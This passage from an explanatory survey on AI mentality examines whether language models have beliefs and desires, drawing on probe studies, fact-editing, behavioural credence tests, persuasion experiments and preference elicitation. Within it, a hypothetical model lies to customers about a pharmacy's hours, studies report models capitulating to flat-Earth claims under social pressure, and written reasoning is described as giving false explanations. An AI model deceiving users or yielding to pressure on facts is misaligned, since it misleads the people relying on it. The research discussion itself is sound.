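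This shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model believes anything. A doctor can estimate a child's age from a hand X-ray because bones change as children grow. The bones carry information about the child's age without believing anything about it. A model might likewise carry information that it never uses. The probe might also be detecting something other than truth. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that in a typical set of test statements, the true ones are also the ones that most Westerners believe and that anyone can easily check online. A probe that detected either of those properties would get the same score.

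### Penguins that cannot fly

Early truth probes had this problem. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained classifiers on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", and reported high accuracy. Herrmann and Levinstein noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. When they added sentences like "Penguins cannot fly" to a set of common facts, accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%. This happened even when they first trained the probes on some other negated sentences.

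Bürger and colleagues later offered an explanation. They found two truth-related directions in the activations. Along one, true statements lie on one side and false statements on the other, whether or not they are negated. Along the other, the sides swap for negated statements.

A simplified example shows how a probe could confuse the two. Let *t* be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose that the activation for each statement is

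*t*·**g** + *t*·*p*·**h**

where **g** and **h** are perpendicular directions, **g** has length 1 and **h** has length 2. To get a probe's score, we multiply the activation by the probe's direction. Since **g**·**g** = 1, **h**·**h** = 4 and **g**·**h** = 0, a probe along **g** + **h** gives a score of *t* + 4*tp*. That is 5*t* for affirmative statements and −3*t* for negated ones. A probe along **g** gives *t* for both.

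| Statement | Activation | Score along **g** + **h** | Score along **g** |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is the capital of France | **g** + **h** | 5 | 1 |
| Penguins can fly | −**g** − **h** | −5 | −1 |
| Penguins cannot fly | **g** − **h** | −3 | 1 |
| Paris is not the capital of France | −**g** + **h** | 3 | −1 |

If a positive score means "true", the probe along **g** + **h** classifies every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. In effect, it detects whether the sentence would be true without the "not", so it classifies both "Penguins can fly" and "Penguins cannot fly" as false.

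Researchers who train only on affirmative statements will tend to find this probe, because true and false affirmative statements are farthest apart along **g** + **h**. They are 2√5, or about 4.5, apart in that direction, but only 2 apart along **g**. If the researchers add equal numbers of negated statements, the **h** parts cancel out, so the average activation is **g** for true statements and −**g** for false ones. A method that compares averages will then find **g**.

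Researchers can easily add negations to a data set, but separating truth from acceptance by scientists, for example, is harder. They can only use statements they are confident about, and scientists accept most of these.

### Four conditions for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that an internal state should meet before we call it belief-like. Each is a matter of degree, and a state could fail any of them:

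- Accuracy: the states should mostly be right about things the model has had every chance to learn. A state that marked long sentences as true and short ones as false would fail, because it would be right about well-known facts only by luck.
- Coherence: the states should be roughly consistent, should cover combinations of claims as well as single claims, and shouldn't depend on wording. A state that marked both sentences about penguins as false would fail.
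- Uniformity: the same way of decoding should work for different subjects. A state that separated truth from falsehood for the sizes of numbers, but not for the locations of cities, would fail.
- Use: the model should rely on the states to produce its output. A state that tracked truth perfectly would still fail if engineers could erase it without changing anything the model wrote.

The accuracy condition is stricter than Lewis's Principle of Charity, which credits Karl with the beliefs he ought to have given his evidence, including reasonable mistakes. Herrmann and Levinstein prefer accuracy mainly because it is easier to test, since nobody can say which falsehoods a model ought to believe after being trained on most of the internet. But they admit that someone who controlled a model's training text could give it terrible beliefs that were reasonable given that text, and that a different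 standard might suit models with specially chosen training data. Accuracy also can't be tested on the questions people would most like to ask, such as what a model thinks about free will, because the researchers don't know the answers.

Researchers can check whether a model's credences are coherent without knowing which statements are true. A model with a credence of 0.7 that the number of stars in the Milky Way is even should have a credence of 0.3 that it is odd, though nobody knows which it is. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used roughly this idea to look for truth directions without labelling any statements as true or false. Their method also failed on negated sentences, and Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because too many things besides belief are coherent. For example, a state that tracked what is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories would be about as consistent as the stories,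 but it would mark "Holmes lives in Baker Street" as true.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the truth direction can differ even between affirmative and negated statements about cities, which is some evidence against uniformity. But truth probes seem to generalise better in larger models. A researcher who compared LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights reported this in a comment on the blog post *how well do truth probes generalise*.

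Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model could track truth in a more piecemeal way. It might then have beliefs in some sense, but no single representation of truth for a probe to find. They also accept that many theories of belief don't require internal representations at all. A dispositionalist could therefore agree that a model fails all four conditions and still think it has beliefs. The conditions suit a representationalist better, who needs to know whether something inside the model plays the right role.

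### Does the model use what a probe finds?

The clearest evidence that a model uses the information probes find in its activations comes from Othello-GPT. Probes had found the state of the board in the model's activations. When Li and colleagues altered those activations but left the list of moves unchanged, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. This worked even for boards that no legal game could reach, so the model can't simply have been recalling games from its training.

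Later work on the same model shows how much a probe's accuracy depends on the labels researchers choose. Linear probes had done poorly at classifying squares as black or white, but Neel Nanda and colleagues found that they did well when the labels were "mine" and "theirs", from the point of view of the player about to move. The model predicts moves for both players in turn, so a black piece is "mine" on one move and "theirs" on the next. A linear probe for "black" therefore has the same problem as a truth probe applied to negated statements, because the direction it needs keeps reversing. Friedman and Duede take this as a warning that researchers may look for their own concepts in a model and miss the ones it uses.

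It is harder to test whether a model uses a representation of truth than whether it uses a representation of Othello pieces, because it is less clear how the model's behavior should change when a belief changes. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs are useful to both honest and deceptive models, which will behave quite differently. Marks and Tegmark avoided this difficulty by asking a model whether a statement was true or false, then checking whether its answer changed when they shifted its activations along the candidate truth direction. The result shows that the direction affects the model's answers, but this is an easy case, because a belief about Paris should affect far more than answers to true-or-false questions.

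*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) tests whether these directions play a part in inference. Suppose a model reads "Omar has a dog" followed by "Omar has a pet". If we shift the activations for the first sentence towards falsehood, the second should come out as less probable. The experiments suggest that truth directions do have this causal role. But the probes' outputs also often changed when the researchers added irrelevant context. A sentence about the weather, for example, shouldn't make it less probable that Omar has a dog.

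In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) tested models against all four conditions. They trained linear probes on the residual stream, a running total of activations that each layer adds to, and on single attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed what the models did. Coherence was only moderate. Training probes on varied data produced truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. The results for single attention heads were particularly encouraging.

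These results are much more favorable to belief in language models than the early failures with negation. Moderate coherence doesn't rule out belief, since people are inconsistent too, and Herrmann and Levinstein set no threshold for it. But Mendozza and Søgaard's conclusion depends on a theory of belief. They say their results support propositional attitudes in language models on some standard accounts, such as minimal functionalism. Schwitzgebel would also want to know whether the models have any conscious experiences, which steering experiments can't establish.

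The probes may also detect an attitude other than belief. A barrister may accept that her client is innocent for the purposes of a trial, and reason and act on that basis, without believing it. Friedman and Duede argue that this kind of acceptance could meet all four conditions, and that only behaviour across a range of situations would distinguish it from belief.

### Degrees of belief

Truth probes sort statements into true and false, but a model might also have credences. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) looks for something similar in ordinary language models, using long strings of symbols from 40 hidden Markov models instead of ordinary text. Hidden Markov models are simple machines that move at random between hidden states and emit symbols. Someone who sees only the symbols can work out a probability for each hidden state. This set of probabilities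 is called a "belief state", and linear probes could recover it from the language models' activations.

The researchers compared their probes with controls for alternative explanations. One was that the probes had picked up only the model's predictions of the next symbol, which the model must encode somewhere. These predictions can differ from belief states. Suppose a machine is about to print two letters, each A or B. In one hidden state it picks the first letter at random and then repeats it, and in another it picks each letter at random. The next letter has a 50% chance of being A in either case, so a model that tracked only the next letter wouldn't need to distinguish the two states. Across the 40 machines, the probes recovered more than the controls did, and the size of the difference tracked the theory's predictions. Where the theory predicted no advantage over next-symbol predictions,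 the researchers found none.

The probes were trained to match the probabilities that an ideal observer would calculate, as with the mice that learned where a pattern was likely to appear. "Belief state" is a technical term here, and the result shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model has a credence. Still, controls like these are a good way to rule out some of the less interesting explanations for a probe's success.

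Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, studied three models that forecast real events. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the events to which it gives a 70% chance do happen. In all three, probes on the intermediate activations were substantially better calibrated than the models' own forecasts.

The title suggests that the models know more than they tell us. That may be true, but a probe could also learn to correct a model's mistakes. Suppose Omar always exaggerates how likely his team is to win. A friend who has noticed this could listen to him and make a better forecast, but her forecast wouldn't be Omar's credence. To show that the probe's number is the model's credence, researchers would need evidence that the model relies on it.

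### Implanting a false fact

Researchers can also try to give a model a belief and see whether the result behaves like a belief. In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues did this with the location of the Eiffel Tower. The language model GPT-J completed "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", but no longer did so when they scrambled its activations for "The Eiffel Tower". By restoring the original activations in one place at a time, they found that a certain middle layer was especially important for bringing "Paris" back. They then changed the weights in that layer so that the model would output "Rome".

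The edited model didn't only repeat the new answer, but would also advise someone who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome. Chalmers, however, describes such edits as fragile. Given "Rome has a tower called", the model didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Edits also seem to affect words more than concepts, since models handle "cheese" and "fromage" separately. If Ana came to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome, she would presumably think of it when someone asked her about towers in Rome. The edit seems to have changed how the model completes some sentences without giving it a belief about where the tower is.

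An edit that changed one fact in a model without changing unrelated ones would be evidence against Ramsey, Stich and Garon's claim that networks which store everything in the same weights contain no separable beliefs. These early edits are weaker evidence, because it isn't clear that they changed a whole belief.

In 2025, Stewart Slocum and colleagues tested how deeply models hold implanted facts. They checked whether a fact affected answers to questions several steps removed from it, and whether it survived when someone challenged the model or had it scrutinise its own answers. They also used probes to check whether the model represented the fact in the same way as things it knew. Neither stating the fact in the prompt nor editing selected weights implanted it deeply. It worked better to train the model further on many documents that a language model had written to be consistent with the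 false fact. Often the fact then behaved much like genuine knowledge. But facts that contradicted basic knowledge about the world remained brittle, and the models represented them differently from genuine knowledge.

This fits the idea that beliefs come in systems. It is easier to convince someone that a pharmacy has moved than that pharmacies don't exist, because the second claim conflicts with much more of what she knows. The experiments also help with the worry that probes merely detect what is true, rather than what the model takes to be true. For ordinary facts, the two nearly always coincide. But if a probe classifies an implanted falsehood as true, it is tracking something about the model and not just about the world. It might still be tracking what the training documents treat as true, which a model could represent without believing.

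### Why a log of thoughts is still a long way off

Chalmers proposes keeping a running log of a system's attitudes, which he calls thought logging. In his simple example, the log for a chess program would record that the program has the goal of winning, judges with a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move. A more ambitious log would also give the system's reasons, by linking each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it, and would identify the mechanisms responsible.

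Even a perfect logger couldn't list everything a system believes. If the system believes that the pharmacy closes at six, it arguably also believes that either the pharmacy closes at six or the moon is made of cheese, and any other claim could replace the one about the moon. Chalmers suggests that a log could include only occurrent attitudes, or only the most significant ones, or that people could search it for the attitudes they care about.

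Current methods fall well short of this. The tracing method that Meng and colleagues used requires many runs of the model for each fact. Standard probes detect only the propositions that researchers train them to detect, so they can't reveal a belief that nobody thought to look for.

Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. They are networks that learn to re-express a model's activations using a very large number of units, only a few of which are active at a time. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, with autoencoders of up to 34 million units. Just under half of the units seemed interpretable, although the interpretations came from Claude itself. One unit became active for text about and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, Claude's responses kept returning to the bridge. Even this unit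 sometimes responded to other bridges.

Most interpretable units seem to stand for concepts. If the units for "pharmacy", "close" and "six" are active, the model may be representing that the pharmacy closes at six, that it doesn't, or that six pharmacies are about to close. There can't be a separate unit for every proposition, because concepts combine in too many ways. With 1,000 names and 200 countries, there are 200,000 propositions about who lives where.

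To recover propositions, researchers need to know how a model binds concepts together. In 2024, Jiahai Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names, a second to find countries, and a third to find which name goes with which country. Together, these can recover the proposition that Greg lives in Italy without a probe made for that proposition. *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* describes a related mechanism in models reading stories about people and objects. The model gives each character, object and state a kind of label based on order, stores the labels together, and uses them to look up the answer later. These methods are promising, but they work on simple, regular texts, and nobody has extended them to everything a model might represent.

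Attitudes are even harder to read. Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, studied how models handle text in which Anna believes a red cup is blue. Capable models answer "blue" when asked about Anna's belief and "red" when asked about the cup. They seem to hold the colour in the same kind of slot in both cases, while a separate mechanism selects which colour to use. When Steele and colleagues moved the slot's contents from one kind of question to the other, the answer shifted 87 to 95% of the way in three models. A probe on the slot alone could therefore recover "blue" without revealing whether blue was the real colour or only what Anna thought. The experiment concerned a character's beliefs, but a model's own attitudes might be just as easy to miss.

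The reasoning that some models write out before they answer is an unreliable thought log, even when it includes goals and probabilities. Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that models often give false explanations of their answers, and the written reasoning probably omits much of what happens inside the model. Chalmers also sees no obvious way to extend probes from belief to other attitudes. Researchers can train a truth probe because they know facts such as that Paris is in France, but to train a probe for goals in the same way, they would need examples in which they already knew the model's goals.

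## Judging a language model's beliefs by its behaviour

Researchers use probes to look for beliefs inside a model, whereas dispositionalists and interpretationists would start with what the model does. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether attributing a belief to a model helps predict its answers.

### One number behind sixteen answers

They gave nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra, 500 cases in each of three domains. Each medical case described a patient who might have chronic kidney disease. Each case in the second domain was the transcript of an unfinished game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them are secretly werewolves, and the unknown was whether a certain player was one. Each case in the third domain described a social science experiment, and the unknown was which of two conditions would produce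 the higher average result.

The researchers asked each model 16 questions about every case:

- Three asked how likely something was, as a number, a range or a phrase such as "somewhat likely".
- One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient.
- Four gave a probability at which the model should act.
- Four offered a bet.
- Four stated how much worse one kind of mistake was than the other.

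The last three kinds of question are matched, so a given credence should lead to the same choice in each. Suppose a bet wins 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise. Someone with credence *p* expects 2*p* − (1 − *p*) points, so she should take the bet when *p* is above 1/3. She should then also screen the patient if told to screen anyone whose risk is at least 1/3, or if told that missing a case is twice as bad as screening a healthy patient.

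Smolin and Wilder then supposed that a model's 16 answers about a case all depend on one hidden number, *z*, which they interpret as its credence. With a complicated enough rule for getting from *z* to the answers, one number could encode any behaviour at all. They therefore allowed only simple rules, on which a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act. One of these rules is

logit P(act) = α + β[logit(*z*) − logit(τ)]

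Here logit(*x*) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], and τ is the threshold implied by the question. The sensitivity β measures how sharply the model responds to the gap between *z* and τ, and α is the model's general tendency towards or against acting.

Suppose two models have the same credence, *z* = 0.4, and for both of them α is 0 and τ is 1/3. The odds for *z* are 2/3 and the odds for τ are 1/2. Their ratio is 4/3, so the odds of acting are (4/3) to the power β. If the first model's β is 5, its odds of acting are about 4.2 to 1, an 81% chance. If the second model's β is 1, its odds are only 4 to 3, a 57% chance, so its choices are nearly random.

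The researchers fitted the rules on some of the cases and tested them on new ones. They estimated *z* from the three likelihood answers alone and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the reverse. For the strongest models, the concordance was about 0.8 to 0.95. Roughly, if a model answered a question differently in two cases, the predictions put those cases in the right order 80 to 95% of the time, while guessing would get 50%. Weaker models did much worse. For the strongest models, rules fitted on two domains also worked well in the third, and rules fitted on two ways of stating the stakes worked for the remaining one. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference to the predictions.

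Weaker models often needed a higher *z* to act when the choice was framed as a bet. The strongest models mostly treated the matching questions alike. For one of the best models, the probability it gave when asked had over 90% of the predictive power of all its other answers combined, so these models' reports fitted well with their choices.

The test compares a model's answers with each other, not with the truth, so a model could be wrong about most of the patients and still pass. That is reasonable, because beliefs can be false. A bigger worry is that very simple systems would also pass. An online calculator that works out a patient's kidney risk and compares it with a threshold would get a perfect score, but few people would say it believes anything. In a blog post, Wilder agrees that predictability isn't enough. He thinks the predictions have to come from treating the system as a roughly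 rational agent that believes what it ought to, given its information. Dennett could add that we can predict what the calculator will do without mentioning beliefs.

Yes-or-no decision problems also leave out most of what Ana does with a belief. Each question gave the model the proposition and the evidence about the case, so the model could form its estimate on the spot. Ana already had her belief about the pharmacy before anyone asked. She remembers it when she sees the clock, combines it with what she knows about the traffic, and gets out of her chair without anyone offering her two options. Nobody argued with the models about their answers either, so the tests didn't show whether the models would stick to them when challenged.

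### Arguing a model out of its beliefs

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) calls a belief "core" when so much else depends on it that people protect it even when they can't answer a challenge to it. For example, if a clever sceptic left Ana unable to prove that two and two make four, she would probably conclude that his argument was flawed.

The researchers tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026. Each conversation began with a claim that contradicted one of five facts: the Earth isn't flat, the Moon landings happened, evolution is true, 2 + 2 = 4, and Madrid is the capital of Spain. After the model rejected the claim, the researchers applied up to 20 turns of pressure without offering any evidence about the claim itself. They appealed to friendship and trust, argued that the model only repeats its training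 data, used its earlier concessions against it, and criticised the way it argued. They counted a model as capitulating if it endorsed the false claim or explicitly suspended judgment.

Every model eventually gave in. The 2025 models typically did so after three to eight turns. Some of the 2026 models resisted the appeals to friendship and gave in only to philosophical arguments about whether they could know anything. One DeepSeek model wrote that the Earth is flat after the user asked it to take a risk "just between us". GPT-4o went on to explain how day and night work on a flat Earth.

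These results are weaker than they sound. Sokol and colleagues ran five conversations for each model and proposition and counted a model as capitulating if it did so even once, so we don't know how often the models gave in. Suspending judgment counted as much as endorsing the falsehood, although a person can suspend judgment briefly without much effect on their life. The paper is also inconsistent about whether a conversation ended once the model capitulated. If it did, the study can't show whether the model would soon have taken its concession back. The researchers didn't test people or less central beliefs in the same way, so the study also can't show that models protect their core beliefs less than people do, or that they protect them no better than trivial ones.

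The study doesn't contradict Smolin and Wilder, whose models faced no pressure. A model can answer plain questions coherently and still change its position after a long argument. Its choices may change too. Friedman and Duede describe a 2025 experiment by Jiayi Geng and colleagues in which models gave opinions on subjects such as banning single-use plastics, then made related choices, such as between single-use and reusable utensils. After the models had debated or read about the subject, their opinions shifted significantly and their choices also shifted.

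### Two answers competing

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a model while someone tries to mislead it. They tested one proposed indicator of consciousness, which requires a system to act on beliefs that it also monitors. They don't claim that meeting this indicator would prove that a model is conscious.

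They might tell a model, for example, that according to *Encyclopedia Britannica* the Infiniti QX is made by Fiat, and then ask who makes it. They used only questions that the model answered correctly (in this case, Nissan) without such interference. The model reasoned in writing before giving a final answer. To see which answer was more prominent along the way, the researchers copied its activations into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x", and checked whether the resulting text mentioned Nissan or Fiat. They scored each answer by how often it turned up and subtracted the false answer's score from the true one's. A positive result means that the true answer dominated. The median results for factual questions were:

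| What the prompt added | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| The false answer | −0.35 | 0.21 |
| The false answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false answer, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to trust its own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
| The false answer, and an instruction to treat the user as authoritative | −0.49 | 0.12 |

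The models gave more weight to an encyclopedia than to Reddit, as a sensible person would. To test whether the dominant answer affects the final one, the researchers added activations for the answer that the model hadn't chosen. Across both models and two tasks, this moved the model's preference in the intended direction in 66.7 to 85.4% of cases, where chance would give 50%. Even a tiny movement counted, so these figures don't measure how often the model changed its answer.

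The models could also monitor these states to some extent. After seeing 30 labelled examples, they classified how prominent an answer was in their own activations as low, medium or high. They were right 42 to 54% of the time on factual questions, where chance is 33%. Llama's classifications were barely better than chance on questions about what a pronoun refers to.

The results suggest that something inside these models responds to evidence and influences what they do, which the behaviour alone couldn't show. But it may not be belief, because the measurement detects an answer such as "Fiat", not the proposition that Fiat makes the car. The false answer was also most dominant when the prompt told the model to treat the user as authoritative. A shop assistant told to treat the customer as always right might also say "Fiat" while privately thinking "Nissan".

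### Belief or acceptance

The shop assistant accepts the claim without believing it, like the barrister who treats her client as innocent for a trial. Suppose Ana is nearly sure that the pharmacy closes at six. When she plans to collect urgent medicine for her mother, she assumes it closes at half past five, to be safe. But if Omar offers her a small bet that afternoon, she bets on six.

Even if probes can't tell belief from acceptance, Friedman and Duede point out that the two change for different reasons. A belief responds to evidence and stays much the same across contexts, whereas acceptance depends on the practical stakes.

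Researchers could therefore vary the purpose and the stakes while keeping the evidence fixed, then do the reverse. If a model only accepts that the pharmacy closes at half past five, it should drop the assumption when someone asks it to bet. If it believes this, its answer should change when it reads a new notice, but not when the errand becomes less urgent. Friedman and Duede recommend varying contexts and stakes in this way but don't report having done it.

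Such a test is difficult because higher stakes can change the sensible choice even when a belief stays the same. The rule in Smolin and Wilder helps to separate the two effects, because higher stakes should change the threshold τ, while a change in what the model takes to be true would change *z*. Their questions varied the stakes from 2 to 1 up to 19 to 1, and a single *z* for each case still predicted the strongest models' choices, which is some evidence that these models didn't change their assumptions to suit the stakes. But the stakes were only a few imaginary points, and no question gave the models the kind of reason for caution that Ana's errand provides.

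On some accounts, people's beliefs are also fragmented, so different situations bring out different ones. Ben, who knew that the bridge was closed but kept driving to it, might be an example. If people's beliefs work this way, a model that relies on a claim in one conversation and ignores it in the next could still believe it.

### The worry about mimicry

A representationalist can object that no amount of behaviour is enough to establish belief. Language models learn from text written by people with beliefs, so we would expect them to write like believers whether or not they are. Their reports about themselves may also only imitate introspection, which is partly why Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues measured activations. Block's lookup table shows that, in principle, a machine could talk like a believer without representing anything it talks about. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore look at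 internal representations as well as dispositions to act. They accept that there is less behavioural evidence about models than about people, but add, in a passage quoted by Friedman and Duede, that "we have perfect internal access to LLMs".

Mimicry could mean repeating what people have written, or it could mean working out what a believer would say. Repetition is a poor explanation of the 16 answers, because the models are unlikely to have read anything that pairs a particular patient with a bet at 9 to 1. To answer coherently, they presumably had to compute something like an estimate of the patient's risk. A representationalist can agree and say that the model's belief, if it has one, is that estimate. The behaviour would then be evidence for the belief but not part of it. To confirm this, someone would have to find the estimate in the activations and test whether changing it changes the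 answers.

Friedman and Duede reply that researchers need to study behaviour first to know what to look for inside a model. Their example, from neuroscience, is weakly electric fish, which sense their surroundings with electric fields. Experimenters had been applying signals to the whole fish. Others watched the fish hunting and realised that prey produce much more localised signals. By imitating those signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism that the earlier experiments would have missed. This is a good reason to study both behaviour and internals, but it doesn't show that behaviour settles what a model believes.

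### Who would the believer be?

Suppose a user shows a chatbot a new notice, and the chatbot now gives the pharmacy's closing time as seven. In thousands of other conversations, the same model still gives it as six. The weights are identical in every conversation, so it is unclear who or what holds each belief. Wilder lists several candidates, including the base model, the model with its developer's instructions, and the model together with a whole conversation. He asks whether a model that can take on different personas is a platform that simulates several agents or one agent with its own beliefs underneath the personas.

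Smolin and Wilder tested part of this with two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For each of 30 cases in each domain, they had a model reason about the case five separate times. They then had it continue from each piece of reasoning five times and give a probability. Differences in the reasoning typically explained about half the variation between answers to the same case. Copies of one model that have read the same evidence can therefore end up with different credences because their reasoning happened to differ. The copies still had a lot in common, and answers that followed one piece of reasoning usually helped to predict choices that followed another.

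What the flat-Earth conversations show depends on whether the believer is a single conversation or the trained model. A single conversation may have changed its mind about the shape of the Earth. But the trained model is unchanged and will presumably say in its next conversation that the Earth is round, which looks more like a temporary lapse than the loss of a belief.

Personas also make it hard to judge a model's beliefs from what it says. If a user asks a model to play a medieval monk, and the monk says that the Sun goes round the Earth, nobody would conclude that the model believes it. But the polite assistant that normally answers is also a character, which developers trained the model to produce.

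### Role play

In 2023, Murray Shanahan and colleagues suggested that we think of all conversation with chatbots in this way. We can talk about what a chatbot believes and wants, as we do with Hamlet, and predict what it will say without supposing that anyone really has those beliefs. *Three frameworks for AI mentality* (Shevlin, 2026) gives an example that suits this view. Anthropic had a version of its model Claude run a vending-machine business. The model claimed to have visited an address in person, and said it would wear a blue blazer and a red tie to deliver goods. A character who runs a shop would plausibly talk like that, though it is hard to credit the model itself with a sensible belief about its tie.

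Shanahan and colleagues offer role play mainly as a useful way to think about models, and avoid strong claims about whether models have mental states. Shevlin considers a stronger view, that models are mere role players with no mental states. One of his objections is that users will find this hard to keep in mind, because companies design companion apps to make them forget it. That is a good reason to worry about the apps, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

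His other objection is that Hamlet makes sense to us because a writer and an actor with real minds decided what he would do. If there is no mind behind the chatbot, something else has to explain why treating it as a believer works so well. A defender could compare the chatbot to the game of exquisite corpse, in which each player adds to a story after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result is readable although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison fits early models, which drifted from one voice to another, but fits current assistants less well because they keep a stable character, analyse images and search the web.

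The last point seems especially important. An actor can play a surgeon without operating on anyone, but an actor who plays a chess champion and keeps beating strong opponents is really playing chess. Suppose a model playing a helpful assistant checks the pharmacy's website, finds that the hours have changed, and plans a new route for Ana. If the model is only pretending to believe that the hours have changed, it's hard to say what a real belief would add, except perhaps conscious experience. By contrast, nothing else the vending-machine model did supported its claim about the tie. Role play therefore explains a model's statements better when the rest of its behaviour doesn't support them.

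Shevlin proposes treating language models as minimal cognitive agents, whose beliefs can be more or less like ours along several dimensions. A model might be good at using information to make decisions but bad at sticking to it under pressure. He thinks this approach is easier to defend for belief than for a state such as nausea, because our concept of belief, unlike our concept of nausea, isn't tied to a particular kind of body.

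### Weaker notions of belief

Another option is to keep the useful part of the concept under a different name. Schwitzgebel's term "belief\*", which he suggested for the lookup table, leaves out conscious experience. Roughly, a model believes\* that the pharmacy closes at six if it gives that closing time when asked, uses it in answering other questions, rarely denies it, and draws the obvious conclusions from it. A model could occasionally deny that the Earth is round after twenty turns of philosophical pressure and still believe\* that it is. Schwitzgebel expects most people to drop the asterisk, because extending the meaning of an old word is easier than continuing to use a new one.

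Chalmers uses the term "generalized propositional attitudes" for states that relate a system to a proposition roughly as beliefs and desires do, but that need not meet every condition for human beliefs and desires. He would identify these attitudes partly from what the system computes, so his log of the system's thoughts could include an attitude that never showed in its output.

These notions can give different answers about lying. Suppose a model tells customers that the pharmacy closes at five, to make them come earlier, but schedules its own deliveries for six. Its behaviour as a whole shows that it doesn't believe\* what it tells them. Now suppose instead that it would act as if the pharmacy closes at five in every situation, including those nobody has tried. Then it believes\* that the pharmacy closes at five, and it isn't lying. On Chalmers's approach, its activations might still show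 that it takes the closing time to be six.

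## Whether language models have desires and values

Anyone who thinks a model lies about the pharmacy's closing time to make customers come earlier credits it with a belief and also, in some sense, a desire for them to come earlier. Most of the evidence about models' desires comes from what they choose, because nobody has the labelled examples needed to train a probe for desires.

### What it takes to want something

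Goldstein and Levinstein borrow a minimal test from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. By this test, a system desires something if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. The condition about beliefs allows for mistakes. If Ana walks to a pharmacy's old address, not knowing it has moved, she still counts as wanting to reach the pharmacy, because her walk would have taken her there if her belief about its location had been true.

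A coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs, seems to pass this minimal test. Given a bug to fix, it splits the job into steps, changes the code, runs tests, and tries something else if they fail. But a thermostat nearly passes too, since it turns on the heating when the room is colder than its setting. Chalmers thinks a thermostat plausibly has a goal, though perhaps not a desire in the ordinary sense. So passing the test doesn't show that a model's desires are much like Ana's.

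Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use a more demanding list of marks of desire, which comes from Timothy Schroeder and which Friedman and Duede set out. A system that desires something typically:

- does whatever it believes is likely to bring it about
- takes pleasure when it seems to be so, and displeasure when it seems not to be
- believes that it is good
- attends to reasons for having it
- has its attention captured by information about whether it is so.

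Three more marks on the list concern what systems want in general. They tend to want what is good, they tend to want what they need to survive and reproduce, and they normally want pleasure and avoid pain. A system has to meet enough of the eight marks, but not all of them. Cappelen and Dever conclude that models have desires. In a passage quoted in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026), they call ChatGPT "a full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent".

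Researchers can test for several of these marks by putting an obstacle in an agent's way to see whether it finds another route, asking it what is good, or letting it choose which documents to read. Friedman and Duede also suggest offering a model options that affect its "survival", though it is unclear what that means for a model, because deleting one copy of the weights leaves the other copies intact and every conversation ends whatever the model chooses.

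Pleasure is the most disputed mark of desire, because a model that writes "I'd be delighted" may only be imitating people. Attention is also hard to judge, because engineers use that word for a mechanism that operates on every text, whether or not the model wants anything. Someone who thinks a being could want things without feeling anything can set pleasure aside and count the other marks, but those marks won't be enough for someone who thinks that wanting essentially involves feeling.

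### Utilities from forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tried to measure what models prefer. They showed 23 models pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", from a list of 500 and asked which one the model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They repeated each question and swapped the order of the options, because a model with no preference often picks the same letter every time.

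They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. In their method, the utility of each outcome varies randomly around an average μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))]

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and larger differences into probabilities nearer 100%.

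Suppose a model compares three outcomes:

- A: the town library opens on Saturdays
- A+: the library opens on Saturdays and Sundays
- B: the town plants fifty trees.

If the averages are 0.6 for A, 1.2 for A+ and 0 for B, and each variance is 0.5, the model will choose A over B 73% of the time, A+ over A 73% of the time, and A+ over B 88% of the time. These preferences are transitive because the model prefers A+ to A, A to B, and A+ to B.

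Suppose that the model usually chooses A over B and A+ over A, but B over A+. No utilities can explain this, since the utility of A would have to be higher than itself. If the model had B, it would swap it for A, then A for A+, then A+ for B, and could keep swapping forever. Two of the eight possible patterns of choice among three options are cycles like this one, so a model that chose at random would produce a cycle a quarter of the time. In the largest models that Mazeika and colleagues tested, the figure was below 1%.

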